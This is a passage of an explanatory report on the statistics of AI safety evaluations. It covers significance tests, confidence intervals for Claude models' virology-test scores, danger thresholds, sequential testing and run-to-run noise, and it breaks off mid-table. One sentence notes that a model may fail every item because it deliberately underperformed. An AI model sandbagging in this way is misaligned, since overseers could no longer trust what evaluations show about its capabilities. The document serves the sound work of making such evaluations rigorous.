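*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that runs McNemar's test, using exact probabilities when two models disagree on fewer than 25 items and an approximation otherwise. For scores averaged over several runs, the library has a test that randomly flips the sign of each item's difference and counts how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. This test too needs at least six items on which the averages differ, but each difference can be a fraction of an item, so the overall gap can be much smaller than six whole items.

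### The virology scores of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports a VCT score of 0.59 and describes it as an improvement over Claude Mythos 5 (0.56), Claude Opus 4.8 (0.47) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.45). Anthropic says it changed the test from earlier cards only to keep its tools compatible, so the four scores should be comparable.

Testing whether the gaps are statistically significant requires the number of questions and the number of runs, but the card reports neither for the VCT. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full set as 279 questions, 172 of which need images, whereas OpenAI gives the total as 322. Anthropic says its VCT questions include images, so its set could be as small as 172.

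According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, the model's mean VCT score was 0.4771, and a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct answer and no wrong one. Each attempt is therefore either right or wrong, but no whole number of right answers out of 322, 279 or 172 gives 0.4771. Anthropic probably averaged several runs for that model or used a set of some other size.

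The next table gives a 95% interval for each gap, in points, under the cautious assumption that each model answered each question once and only the averages are known.

| Comparison | Gap | 322 questions | 172 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 | −4.6 to 10.6 | −7.4 to 13.4 |
| Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 | 12 | 4.3 to 19.7 | 1.5 to 22.5 |
| Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 14 | 6.4 to 21.6 | 3.5 to 24.5 |
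| Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 | 9 | 1.3 to 16.7 | −1.5 to 19.5 |
| Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 | 11 | 3.3 to 18.7 | 0.5 to 21.5 |
| Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 2 | −5.7 to 9.7 | −8.5 to 12.5 |

The confidence interval for Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 excludes zero at either size, but the interval for its 3-point lead over Mythos 5 includes zero by a wide margin. More runs and a paired analysis might make that lead significant, but only barely. With 322 questions, a correlation of 0.5 and unlimited runs, the standard error of the gap would be 1.6 points, so a 3-point lead would still fall just short of significance. A correlation of 0.6 would make it just significant. Only Anthropic has the item-level results that could settle the question.

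Small gaps are also harder to interpret because Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model, including versions without safeguards, and reports the highest score among them to estimate the model's ceiling. This is sensible for a safety test, but the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five equally capable snapshots each answered 322 questions once, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 points above their shared long-run average, which is nearly the model's whole lead over Mythos 5. The bias cancels only if the other model had a similar number of snapshots and runs.

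Anthropic gives that lead little weight. It finds that Opus 5 performs comparably to Mythos 5 overall on the automated biology tests, which is consistent with the interval. It ranks Mythos 5 as the stronger model based on other evidence, including a trial in which a model ran a 24-hour protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its one run, while an early version of Opus 5 failed to do so in both of its runs. These counts are very weak evidence of a difference. If the models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, it would be the Mythos 5 run a third of the time. Anthropic notes that it has not repeated the experiments at scale, and gives more weight to how Opus 5 failed, which was by getting stuck checking its own work.

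### Why significant gaps come out too large

A short test misses some real differences between models and makes the ones it detects look bigger than they are, because only an unusually large observed gap can pass the cut-off for statistical significance.

Suppose a new model is truly 10 points better than the old one, and the evaluator compares them on 50 items with one run each, under the assumptions of the paired table. The standard error of the gap is 9.1 points, so the observed gap must reach 18 points to be significant, which happens about 19% of the time. The average gap in those cases is 23 points, more than twice the true gap. On a 20-item test, the average significant gap would be about 35 points, and roughly one significant result in 27 would show the old model as better.

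Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse, or a type M error (M for magnitude). More power removes most of it. With ten runs per item on the 50-item test, the average statistically significant gap falls to between 13 and 14 points. At 80% power, the exaggeration is about an eighth of the true gap.

The winner's curse exaggerates gaps when they are selected for their size or significance, as when a reader remembers only the statistically significant gaps in the card or a newspaper reports only the most striking one. A developer avoids it by publishing every score whatever the result, as Anthropic does in the VCT comparison. Readers can guard against it by quoting each gap with its interval. Opus 5's 12-point lead over Opus 4.8, for example, could be as small as 4 points.

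### Comparing several models at once

Each additional comparison raises the chance of a false positive. If four models were equally capable and an evaluator tested all six pairs at the 5% level, she would find at least one significant difference about 20% of the time. With ten models, which make 45 pairs, she would find at least one about 63% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest and divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is a little less strict and gives the same protection. It sorts the comparisons from the strongest evidence to the weakest, tests the first at 5% divided by the number of comparisons, tests the next at 5% divided by one fewer, and continues until one fails. With 322 questions, three of the six VCT comparisons remain significant under Holm's method: both of Opus 5's leads over the older models and Mythos 5's lead over Sonnet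 5. Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is no longer significant. With 172 questions, none of the six is significant under Holm's method.

Even a long test can fail to separate models with close scores. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. After he applied Holm's correction to all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant if tested alone. He used an unpaired test because the item-level results were not public. A paired test might have found some of these gaps significant.

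Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. In a paired comparison on 50 items with one run, testing each of six pairs of models at the Bonferroni level raises the minimum detectable difference from 26 to 32 points. This loss is reasonable for a leaderboard but harder to justify in a safety assessment, where the question is usually whether one new model exceeds one earlier model that the developer has already judged acceptable. An evaluator who names that comparison before seeing the results needs no correction for the other pairs. If she has to screen many pairs, she can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, also in Chandrahas's library, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences she reports and so misses fewer real differences than Bonferroni.

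### Whether large jumps make small tests good enough

Defenders of short tests can argue that their limits matter little when each generation of models is far better than the last. If a new model goes from 30% to 70%, 50 items are plenty, and a developer gains little from paying experts to write 300 more. Large differences do occur. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of the long virology tasks in Anthropic's system card, while Claude Sonnet 4, released with it, scored 0.55.

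But the changes between models are uneven. On the VCT, Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.8 and 5 scored 0.43, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.59. Only the last change, 12 points, is large, and a 50-item test would have had about a 26% chance of detecting even that one with one run per item, or about 70% with ten. A developer who sizes a test for 30-point jumps assumes that the next dangerous increase will come in a single step.

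Relying on a short test is riskiest when the developer treats an undetected difference as reassurance. On the 33 bioweapons questions, Claude Opus 4 outdid experts on 17 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 18, and Anthropic concluded that they perform comparably. With one run each, the minimum detectable difference on 33 items is about 31 percentage points, so Opus 4 could have been much better on the wider subject without the test showing it.

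The creative biology set has the same problem over a longer period. Opus 4 scored 0.45 ± 0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41 ± 0.1, which Anthropic took as weak evidence against a strong increase in capability. If the margins are 95% half-widths and the scores are treated as independent, the interval for the gap runs from −9 to +17 points. Opus 4.1 then scored 0.488 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.524. Each model is about four points ahead of the one before, which this set cannot distinguish from no change, but the steps add up to 11 points. Anthropic warns of this "frog-boiling effect" and declines to treat the test as strong evidence that a capability is absent. Comparing every new model with the same old one, rather than with its immediate predecessor, measures the total gain. Even then, if Opus 4.5's margin was similar to Opus 4's, the 11-point gap from Sonnet 3.7 would be within the combined margin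 of about 13 points.

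## Deciding whether a score is above or below a danger threshold

Rule-out tests compare a model's score with a fixed danger threshold instead of another model's score. This comparison is easier because the threshold has no sampling error, but the model's score still has some. If the threshold is 80%, a model that scores 76% on 50 items may well have a domain score above it.

An evaluator needs separate one-sided tests to conclude that a model is below or above an 80% threshold. To conclude that it is below, she calculates how often a model with a domain score of exactly 80% would score as low as this one did. If the answer is 5% or less, she accepts the conclusion. To conclude that it is above, she calculates how often a model at exactly 80% would score as high as this one did.

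### Scores that settle nothing

A model whose domain score is exactly at the 80% threshold gets 12 or fewer of 20 items right 3% of the time, and 13 or fewer 9% of the time. A model therefore needs 12 or fewer correct answers to count as below the threshold. A model at exactly 80% gets all 20 items right 1% of the time and at least 19 right 7% of the time, so a model needs a perfect score to count as above the threshold. A count from 13 to 19 doesn't establish whether the model is above or below it.

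| Items | Below 80% | Undecided | Above 80% | Chance of showing that a 70% model is below | Chance of showing that a 90% model is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0–12 | 13–19 | 20 | 23% | 12% |
| 50 | 0–34 | 35–44 | 45–50 | 43% | 62% |
| 100 | 0–72 | 73–86 | 87–100 | 70% | 88% |

On a 20-item test, the evaluator can't tell from a score between 65% and 95% whether a model is above or below the threshold, and would recognise a model with a domain score of 90% as above it only one time in eight. With 100 items, scores from 73% to 86% are still undecided. Models close to the threshold nearly always score in the undecided range. On the 50-item test, a model with a domain score of 75% does so 83% of the time.

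The developer's score of 30 out of 50 is low enough to place the model below an 80% threshold, but it doesn't show whether the model is above or below a threshold between about 48% and 71%. A developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the score can therefore often determine the conclusion. For example, a score of 36 out of 50 places the model below a threshold of 85% but is inconclusive for one of 80%.

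### Who has to prove what

The same score can lead to opposite decisions depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a model answers 40 of the 50 items correctly, which puts it exactly at the 80% threshold. If the developer must show that the model is below the threshold, the model gets the stricter protections because it scored above 34. If an auditor must show that the model is above the threshold, it is released without those protections because it scored below 45.

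*The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation*, an article on US law, describes the same choice for new chemicals. A regulator can presume that a substance is safe or unsafe until someone proves otherwise. According to the article, there is no obvious way to prove safety, because a single harmful case outweighs any number of harmless ones. A numerical threshold avoids part of this difficulty. A developer can show by testing that a model's success rate is below a stated figure, even though no test can prove that the model will never succeed.

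When the developer must prove that a model is below the threshold, short tests will often restrict harmless models. If the domain score is really 70%, a 50-item test fails to clear the model 57% of the time, though the developer can reduce this risk by paying for more items. When the auditor must prove that the model is above the threshold, the developer gains from keeping the test short, since a model with a domain score of 90% has an 88% chance of going undetected on 20 items and only a 12% chance on 100. This is a strong argument for making the developer prove safety wherever the developer also decides the test's length.

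The burden of proof can also depend on what people already know. ITRC's *Project Life Cycle Stages*, guidance for US groundwater sites from a coalition of state regulators, presumes that a site under clean-up is still contaminated. To close the site, its owner must show that the upper confidence limit of the measurements, not just their average, is below the permitted level. Anthropic reasons similarly about whether a model can help with known biological and chemical weapons. As a precaution, it had already treated Claude Sonnet 4.6 as having this capability, and it treats Claude Opus 5 the same way because Opus 5 is more capable in general.

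The strength of evidence needed to release a model depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a rule for this. If releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is dangerous are below 1 to L. Starting from even odds and with L at 100, the results must be at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. A score of 30 out of 50 is 187 times as likely from a model with a true accuracy of 60% as from one with 80%, so it passes, while a score of 31 does not. The result also depends on what accuracy counts as safe. If it is 70% instead of 60%, a score of 30 is only 61 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, so it no longer passes.

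An evaluator who prefers not to assign prior odds can lower the permitted error rate instead. Reducing the allowed chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold from 5% to 1% lowers the cut-off on 50 items from 34 to 32. The chance of clearing a model whose domain score is 70% then falls from 43% to 22%.

### How much a run of failures rules out

For some tasks any success is alarming, and the threshold is a low success rate such as 10% or 1%. The best result the developer can hope for is then no successes at all. A model that succeeds at a rate r fails all n independent items with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this probability equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the exact 95% upper bound after zero successes:

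upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the bound for small drug trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest, and also uses it to plan a trial's size. In its example, if none of seven patients loses hearing, one can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%. Drug regulators use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains in a review of drug-safety methods. The rule puts the upper bound at 3/n, where n is the number of patients, and is close to the exact figure except when n is very small.

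| Items, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 92% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |

Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 items without a success, and Kaur calculates that ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Such low rates can matter when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. This applies best to cyberattacks, where a program can often check whether an attempt worked. In biology, an attacker may have no quick way to tell the one good answer from the 99 bad ones.

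A test of 20 items cannot show at the 5% significance level that a model's success rate is below 10%, because a model with a rate of exactly 10% fails all 20 items 12% of the time. The shortest test that can show this has 29 items, and the model must fail every one. With 50 items, the developer can allow one success, because a model with a 10% rate has at most one success only 3.4% of the time. If the true rate is 2%, the 50-item test has 74% power, so 26% of the time the model succeeds at least twice and the developer cannot clear it.

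Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more items. Suppose a model always solves 5% of the items in a domain and never solves the rest. A set of 50 items has a 7.7% chance of containing none of the solvable ones. In that case, running each item six times would produce 300 failures, which would appear to rule out a 1% rate even though the true rate is 5%.

The developer also has to state what unit the rate counts, such as prompts or responses. Kaur's example is an older test of harmful responses in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts on which the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of harmful responses would better describe what users receive, but readers cannot calculate it from the published count, which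 does not include how many of the five responses to each prompt were harmful.

### Testing the claim that a capability is absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this reasoning to AI evaluations in general. They argue that current practice readily shows that a model can do something, but rarely gives rigorous evidence that its success rate is too low to matter for policy. Their test uses the number of successes in n independent trials to judge whether the true success rate is below a safety threshold. They derive exact tests and power curves, so an evaluator can work out in advance what a given number of trials could establish.

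Applying these tools to published data showed that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. Low power would not invalidate a result that reached the cut-off, but it matters when a developer reports a few failures as reassurance and the test had little or no chance of reaching the cut-off. A 20-item test has zero power to show a rate below 10%, even if the model fails every item.

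Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose sequential testing, in which the evaluator checks the results as they arrive and stops once they are clear. The ordinary cut-offs can't be used this way, because each extra check adds another chance of error. Suppose a developer plans to clear a model if it fails all of the first 29 items, and otherwise to continue to 50 items and clear it if it succeeds on no more than one. Each rule alone would wrongly clear a model with a 10% success rate less than 5% of the time, but together they do so 6.4% of the time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator who keeps checking an ordinary test after every observation, without limit, is certain to get a false positive eventually.

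A sequential test avoids this by tracking how many times as likely the results are under an acceptable success rate as under the threshold rate. If the threshold is 10% and the acceptable rate is 2%, each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.98/0.90 = 1.089, and each success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. The evaluator clears the model if the ratio reaches 20. If the true rate is 10% or more, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks it. A model that fails the first 36 items is cleared at that point. One success among those items delays clearance to the 56th item if the model fails all the others. At a true rate of 2%, the test stops after 36 items about half the time.

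The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, adds a second limit at which the evaluator stops trying to clear the model. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that when the capability is absent, their version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees. This would be useful where experts grade the answers by hand or each attempt takes a day. It saves less on a test that already exists and is cheap to run, since the developer has already paid for the items. The evaluator must put the items in random order, because a run of hard ones at the start could otherwise lead them to clear the model too early.

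Sequential tests need the same minimum number of items as fixed tests to clear a model with zero successes. Any rule that clears a model after N straight failures also clears a model with a 1% success rate at least 0.99ᴺ of the time, so N must be at least 299 to keep that probability below 5%. Sequential tests save items only compared with fixed tests long enough to tolerate a few successes.

Zhou and colleagues let the auditor choose each new case in light of earlier results. Their method addresses robustness, meaning whether a system performs well enough on every sizeable kind of input, and it tests two opposing hypotheses at once. The first is that the system is robust. The second, the auditor's hypothesis, is that her search strategy will find a kind of input on which the system falls below the required standard. She can reject either, or neither if the evidence is still weak. In their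 experiments the tests sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. But rejecting the auditor's hypothesis shows only that the system passed this particular audit, unless her strategy was sure to find any weakness eventually. The same caution would apply to a search for the kind of task at which a model is dangerously good.

A developer that tests several capabilities faces the same problem as one that compares several models. If five capabilities were exactly at their thresholds, separate tests at the 5% level would wrongly clear at least one about 23% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore apply the Simes method and the stricter Bonferroni correction, which would test each of the five at the 1% level. With 50 items, a test at the 1% level can show that the success rate is below 10% only if the model has no successes, while a test at the 5% level allows one. The stricter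 level reduces the power at a true rate of 2% from 74% to 36%.

The correction is unnecessary if the developer makes only one claim, that all five capabilities are below their thresholds, and drops it if the model fails any test. If a capability is actually above its threshold, the model would pass that test, and so allow the false claim, at most 5% of the time. But a model with a 2% rate on every capability would pass all five tests only 22% of the time, assuming each test has 74% power and the results are independent.

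### The thresholds in the Claude Opus 5 card

Anthropic sets thresholds in its Claude Opus 5 card for three kinds of automated test related to known biological weapons. On two long virology tasks, an end-to-end score above 0.80 counts as notable capability. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one, which Anthropic describes as meeting the benchmark, and 0.872 on the other, which it describes as exceeding it. Anthropic gives no margin of error or number of attempts in its discussion of the scores.

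The score of 0.802 is 0.2 percentage points above the threshold. Showing at the 5% level that the model's long-run average on this task exceeds 0.80 would require a standard error of about 0.12 points or less. If single attempts had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would take nearly 7,000 attempts, while about six would be enough for the score of 0.872. Anthropic also reports the highest score over several snapshots of the model, which makes such a narrow pass even less informative. A score of 0.802 is therefore too close to the threshold to show which side the model's long-run average is on, and so would 0.798 be.

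On the VCT, the threshold is the average score of human experts, 0.221, and Opus 5 scored 0.59. A test with only 20 questions would have shown a gap this large more than nine times out of ten, if the experts' average is treated as exact. A short test can be enough when the model's ability is far from the threshold.

The lower of the gene-synthesis test's two levels of concern requires success on all ten pathogens. Opus 5 succeeded on seven, about as many as Claude Opus 4.8. Even a model with an independent 90% chance on each pathogen would succeed on all ten only 35% of the time, and it would need a 93% chance on each to do so half the time. Opus 5's result does not rule out a 90% chance on each pathogen, since a model at that level would succeed on seven or fewer 7% of the time.

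The higher level of concern requires a more complete success, but on only one pathogen. A model with a 10% chance of such a success on each pathogen would reach the higher level 65% of the time. Adding pathogens to the test would make the lower level harder to reach and the higher level easier, even if the model stayed the same. A threshold based on an average score does not have this problem.

Anthropic does not base its main conclusions on these borderline scores. It applies the protections for known weapons as a precaution, so a score of 0.75 on the first virology task would have led to the same decision. On the gene-synthesis test, Anthropic says Opus 5 does not meet the lower concern level, but doubts that differences between models on this test carry over to comparable real-world tasks.

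The decision about novel weapons is harder to defend statistically. Opus 5 exceeded a benchmark of notable capability on both automated tests related to novel weapons. On one of them, its average over eight attempts beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants. Anthropic calls the tests early indicators of skills that are necessary but not sufficient, so passing them does not settle whether Opus 5 crosses the threshold, although a clear failure would have been reassuring. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that it does not, mainly because it judged Claude Mythos 5 the stronger model on long projects.

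*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. Anthropic does give its reasons in this case, but they rest on a handful of projects, too few to estimate an error rate.

### One success as proof of a capability

Some evaluators think sample size doesn't matter once a model has done something dangerous. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task conclusively shows that a system has the capability, which sets a lower bound on what it can do. For example, GPT-6 Astra succeeded against a browser after 29 hours. That first success showed the capability before anyone repeated it, and testing more targets would not have changed that.

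Failures are weaker evidence than successes. The statistician Senn (1993) explains why in a discussion of trials meant to show that two drugs work equally well. We can be sure that a trial was capable of finding a difference only if it finds one. If it finds none, the drugs may be equivalent or the trial may have been poor, and we cannot tell which from the result alone. Similarly, a model may fail every item because it lacks the capability, because the evaluator gave it bad instructions or too little time, or because it deliberately underperformed. The upper bounds calculated after zero successes do not account for poor testing or deliberate underperformance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It also treats the worst behaviour that evaluators find as only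 a lower bound on what could happen.

Kaur proposes running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability, which she calls a positive control. Suppose a team of testers brings out a dangerous skill 90% of the time if the model has it, and wrongly reports it 10% of the time if the model does not. One failed attempt then divides the odds that the model has the skill by nine. If the team instead wrongly reported the skill 85% of the time, a failed attempt would divide the odds by only 1.5. Kaur says that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. She also warns against counting every prompt as a separate trial, because a tester who adapts each of 100 prompts to the previous answer has run only one trial.

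An apparent success can be false too. A model that guesses will get some multiple-choice questions right, so the argument from a single success works only for tasks that are very hard to complete by luck. Grading errors matter even more. If a grader passes 10% of wrong answers, a model with no ability will have at least one "success" on 50 items 99.5% of the time. Someone therefore has to check the success and, if possible, get the model to repeat it. If a model without the capability would appear to succeed one time in 20, and a model with it would always succeed, then a success is 20 times as likely from the capable model.

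Even a genuine success is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed again. After one success in 50 items, the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.05% to about 11%, or from roughly one success in 2,000 attempts to one in nine. Success at one task also doesn't show how well the skill carries over to others, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* acknowledges.

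A single success can be evidence for the lower of two rates. If the question is whether a model succeeds 10% or 5% of the time, one success in 50 favours 5% by about seven to one, because a model at 10% should have succeeded about five times. No successes would favour 5% by about 15 to one. Kaur shows that no successes is stronger evidence than a single success when the two rates are high, and weaker when they are low. With 50 items and an acceptable rate half the dangerous one, the two results are equally strong evidence when the dangerous rate is about 1.4%.

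One verified success in 50 proves that the model has the capability and shows, at the 5% level, that it succeeds less than 10% of the time. Which finding should decide whether to release the model depends on how many attempts an attacker could make and whether they could recognise a successful one.

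## Rerunning the same items to check a reported score

The most direct way to check a score is to run the same model on the same items again. Suppose the auditor has all 50 items of the invented test, the model that scored 60%, and the developer's instructions for running it. She is checking only whether the developer's score is right for these items, so she does not need to know how well they represent their domain.

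If the set happens to be easy, both scores rise equally, so item variance cancels when she subtracts one from the other. Only run-to-run variation is left. If the developer ran each item K₁ times and the auditor runs each K₂ times, then

variance of the gap = run variance × (1/K₁ + 1/K₂) / n

Under uniform difficulty the run variance is 1/6, so with one run each on 50 items the standard error of the gap is 8.2 points. Multiplying the standard error by 2.80, as in comparisons between different models, gives the smallest true gap she would detect 80% of the time. The table shows this gap in percentage points.

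| Items | One run each | Ten runs each | 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | 11 | 3.6 |
| 33 | 28 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 23 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 16 | 5 | 1.6 |

If the developer and the auditor both run the items enough times, the auditor can detect a gap of any size between their scores, even on 20 items. If the developer ran each of 50 items only once, the auditor cannot reliably detect a gap smaller than 16 points, however many runs she does herself. She may gain more by asking the developer for nine more runs than by adding 90 of her own.

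Suppose an auditor runs each item once and the model gets 26 of 50 correct, or 52%, against the developer's reported 60%. Two honest single runs of the same model would differ by at least four items about 39% of the time, so she has no grounds for doubting the developer. The gap would be statistically significant only if the model got 21 or fewer items correct, or 39 or more. If she and the developer had each run every item ten times and averaged 52% and 60%, the same gap would be 3.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one in 500 audits.

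### When the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails

These figures depend on the uniform-difficulty assumption, under which a model would get the same result in all five runs on only a third of the items. Recent measurements suggest that real models are more consistent.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one model five times on 32 scenarios, using a mid-range model to expose variation.

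| Model and test | Items | Share with the same result in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-difficulty assumption | Any number | 33% |
| GLM-5.1, AgentLens | 32 | 50% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 63% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 73% |
| Average of 16 models, programming problems | 99 | 80% |

None of these is a dangerous capability test, but all of them indicate that the first table probably overstates the noise in a rerun. An auditor can therefore often detect smaller gaps than the table shows.

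GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% on the 99 problems, almost the same as the invented model. Its run variance was 0.055, a third of what uniform difficulty implies. On a 50-item test with one run each, that variance would reduce the smallest detectable gap from 23 points to 13. Scores of 30 and 26 would then be a little more suspicious, since chance would produce a gap that large 13% of the time. A rerun with 24 or fewer correct would be significantly lower than 30.

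This steadiness does not help estimate the domain score. GPT-4.1's item variance was 0.188, more than twice the figure under uniform difficulty, so even unlimited runs on 50 such items would leave a standard error of 6.1 points instead of 4.1. The 95% interval for GPT-4.1's score on the actual 99 problems was 4.1 points wide, while the interval for its score on problems of that kind was 18.2 points wide. An auditor could reproduce the developer's number almost exactly without learning more about how the model would do on other items. In the extreme case, where the model always solves the same 30 items and always fails the other 20, every rerun gives 60%, but the standard error for the domain score is still 6.9 points.

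The auditor can estimate the run variance herself by running the set twice and counting the items whose result changes. On average, the share of items that change is twice the run variance. If five of 50 items change, the run variance is about 0.05, and the standard error of a gap between two single runs is about 4.5 points. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five changes. One run per item gives no estimate of run variance, which is the main reason Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs.

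### Confirming that two scores agree

An auditor who finds no significant gap has not shown that the scores agree. If the developer and the auditor each run the same 20 items once, and item difficulty is uniformly distributed, the auditor would miss a true gap of 30 points about 36% of the time and a gap of 20 points about 66% of the time.

An evaluator who wants to confirm that a rerun agrees with the reported score needs an equivalence test. She chooses a margin, the largest gap between the scores that she will ignore, and then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests whether she can reject a true gap above the margin, and the other whether she can reject a true gap below its negative. If she can reject both, she can conclude that the scores agree to within the margin. Equivalently, she can check that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between those two limits.

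The margin she can expect to confirm is wider than the gap she can detect. A 5% error rate for each test requires 1.645 standard errors. For both tests to succeed 80% of the time when the true gap is zero, each can fail only 10% of the time, which adds another 1.28 standard errors. The smallest margin is therefore 2.93 standard errors, shown here in points under uniform difficulty.

| Items | One run each | Ten runs each | 100 runs each |
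|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 12 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 24 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 17 | 5.3 | 1.7 |

Even an exact match between two single runs proves little. If the original run and the auditor's rerun both get 30 of 50, the 90% interval for the gap still extends 13 points either way.

Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. To confirm agreement to within five points, each side needs about 1,150 graded answers, such as 23 runs on 50 items or 35 runs on 33. Marking that many takes little effort when a program does it, but it would be a large job on Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions, which experts mark by hand. Fewer answers are needed if the model varies less between runs, and about 370 would be enough with GPT-4.1's run variance.

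The right margin depends on the decision the score supports. If the danger threshold is 80% and the developer reports 60%, agreement to within ten points is probably enough. With many runs, a gap can be statistically significant and still lie inside the margin. For example, averages of 60% and 54.6% over ten runs of 50 items differ by more than chance would explain, but the 90% interval for the gap ends just below ten points. The auditor should then report both that the scores differ and that the gap is within the margin.

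### Where run-to-run variation comes from

Most of the variation between runs is deliberate. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each one at random from a list of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory it gives the same answer every time.

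In practice it does not, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order matters. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100, but adding the two 0.4s first and then 100 gives 101. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. According to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes from this work, the variation mainly occurs because server load, and with it the batch size, changes unpredictably. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the graphics processors as causes. It finds the problem worst in reasoning models, where a tiny rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought.

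Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on the same 500 tasks and found that the standard deviation of an agent's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. It was no smaller at temperature 0. Two runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended in different solutions. On 50 similar tasks, the standard deviations would be about three times as large, or 2 to 6 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises their power analysis as showing that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of all 500 tasks. A 50-item test would need about 90 runs.

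Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature. In his example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, so run variance disappears but item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances instead run from 1/3 to 1, the average score also changes, from 67% to 75%. An auditor could reproduce the temperature-0 score very easily, but it would measure the model's performance at temperature 0 rather than at the original temperature.

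A grader can also mark the same answers differently on a second pass. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge which of two models gave the better answer to each of 500 prompts, then repeated the judging with the same answers and instructions at temperature 0. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point on a 100-point scale because the changes went both ways and mostly cancelled out. They would cancel less well on a short test. If regrading flipped ten of 50 pass/fail marks at random, the score would typically move by about six points, even though the answers were the same. Marking against a fixed answer key is probably steadier than judging which answer is better, but the auditor can check this by regrading the developer's saved answers before she runs the model.

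Other repeated measurements show that the noise is hard to guess in advance. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, and its score had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points. *AgentSWE* (2026) evaluated an unchanged agent four or five times on each of several benchmarks. The standard deviation was 7.8 on OSWorld, 4.5 on the steadiest benchmark and 20.8 on the least steady. Estimates from so few repeats are rough, but the large gap between the two OSWorld results suggests that auditors should measure the noise for their own model and set-up.

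### Differences that more runs cannot remove

Extra runs average out chance, but they do not help if the auditor's set-up differs from the developer's. They only make the resulting gap more clearly significant. Some of these differences are far larger than the noise:

| What changed | Model and test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
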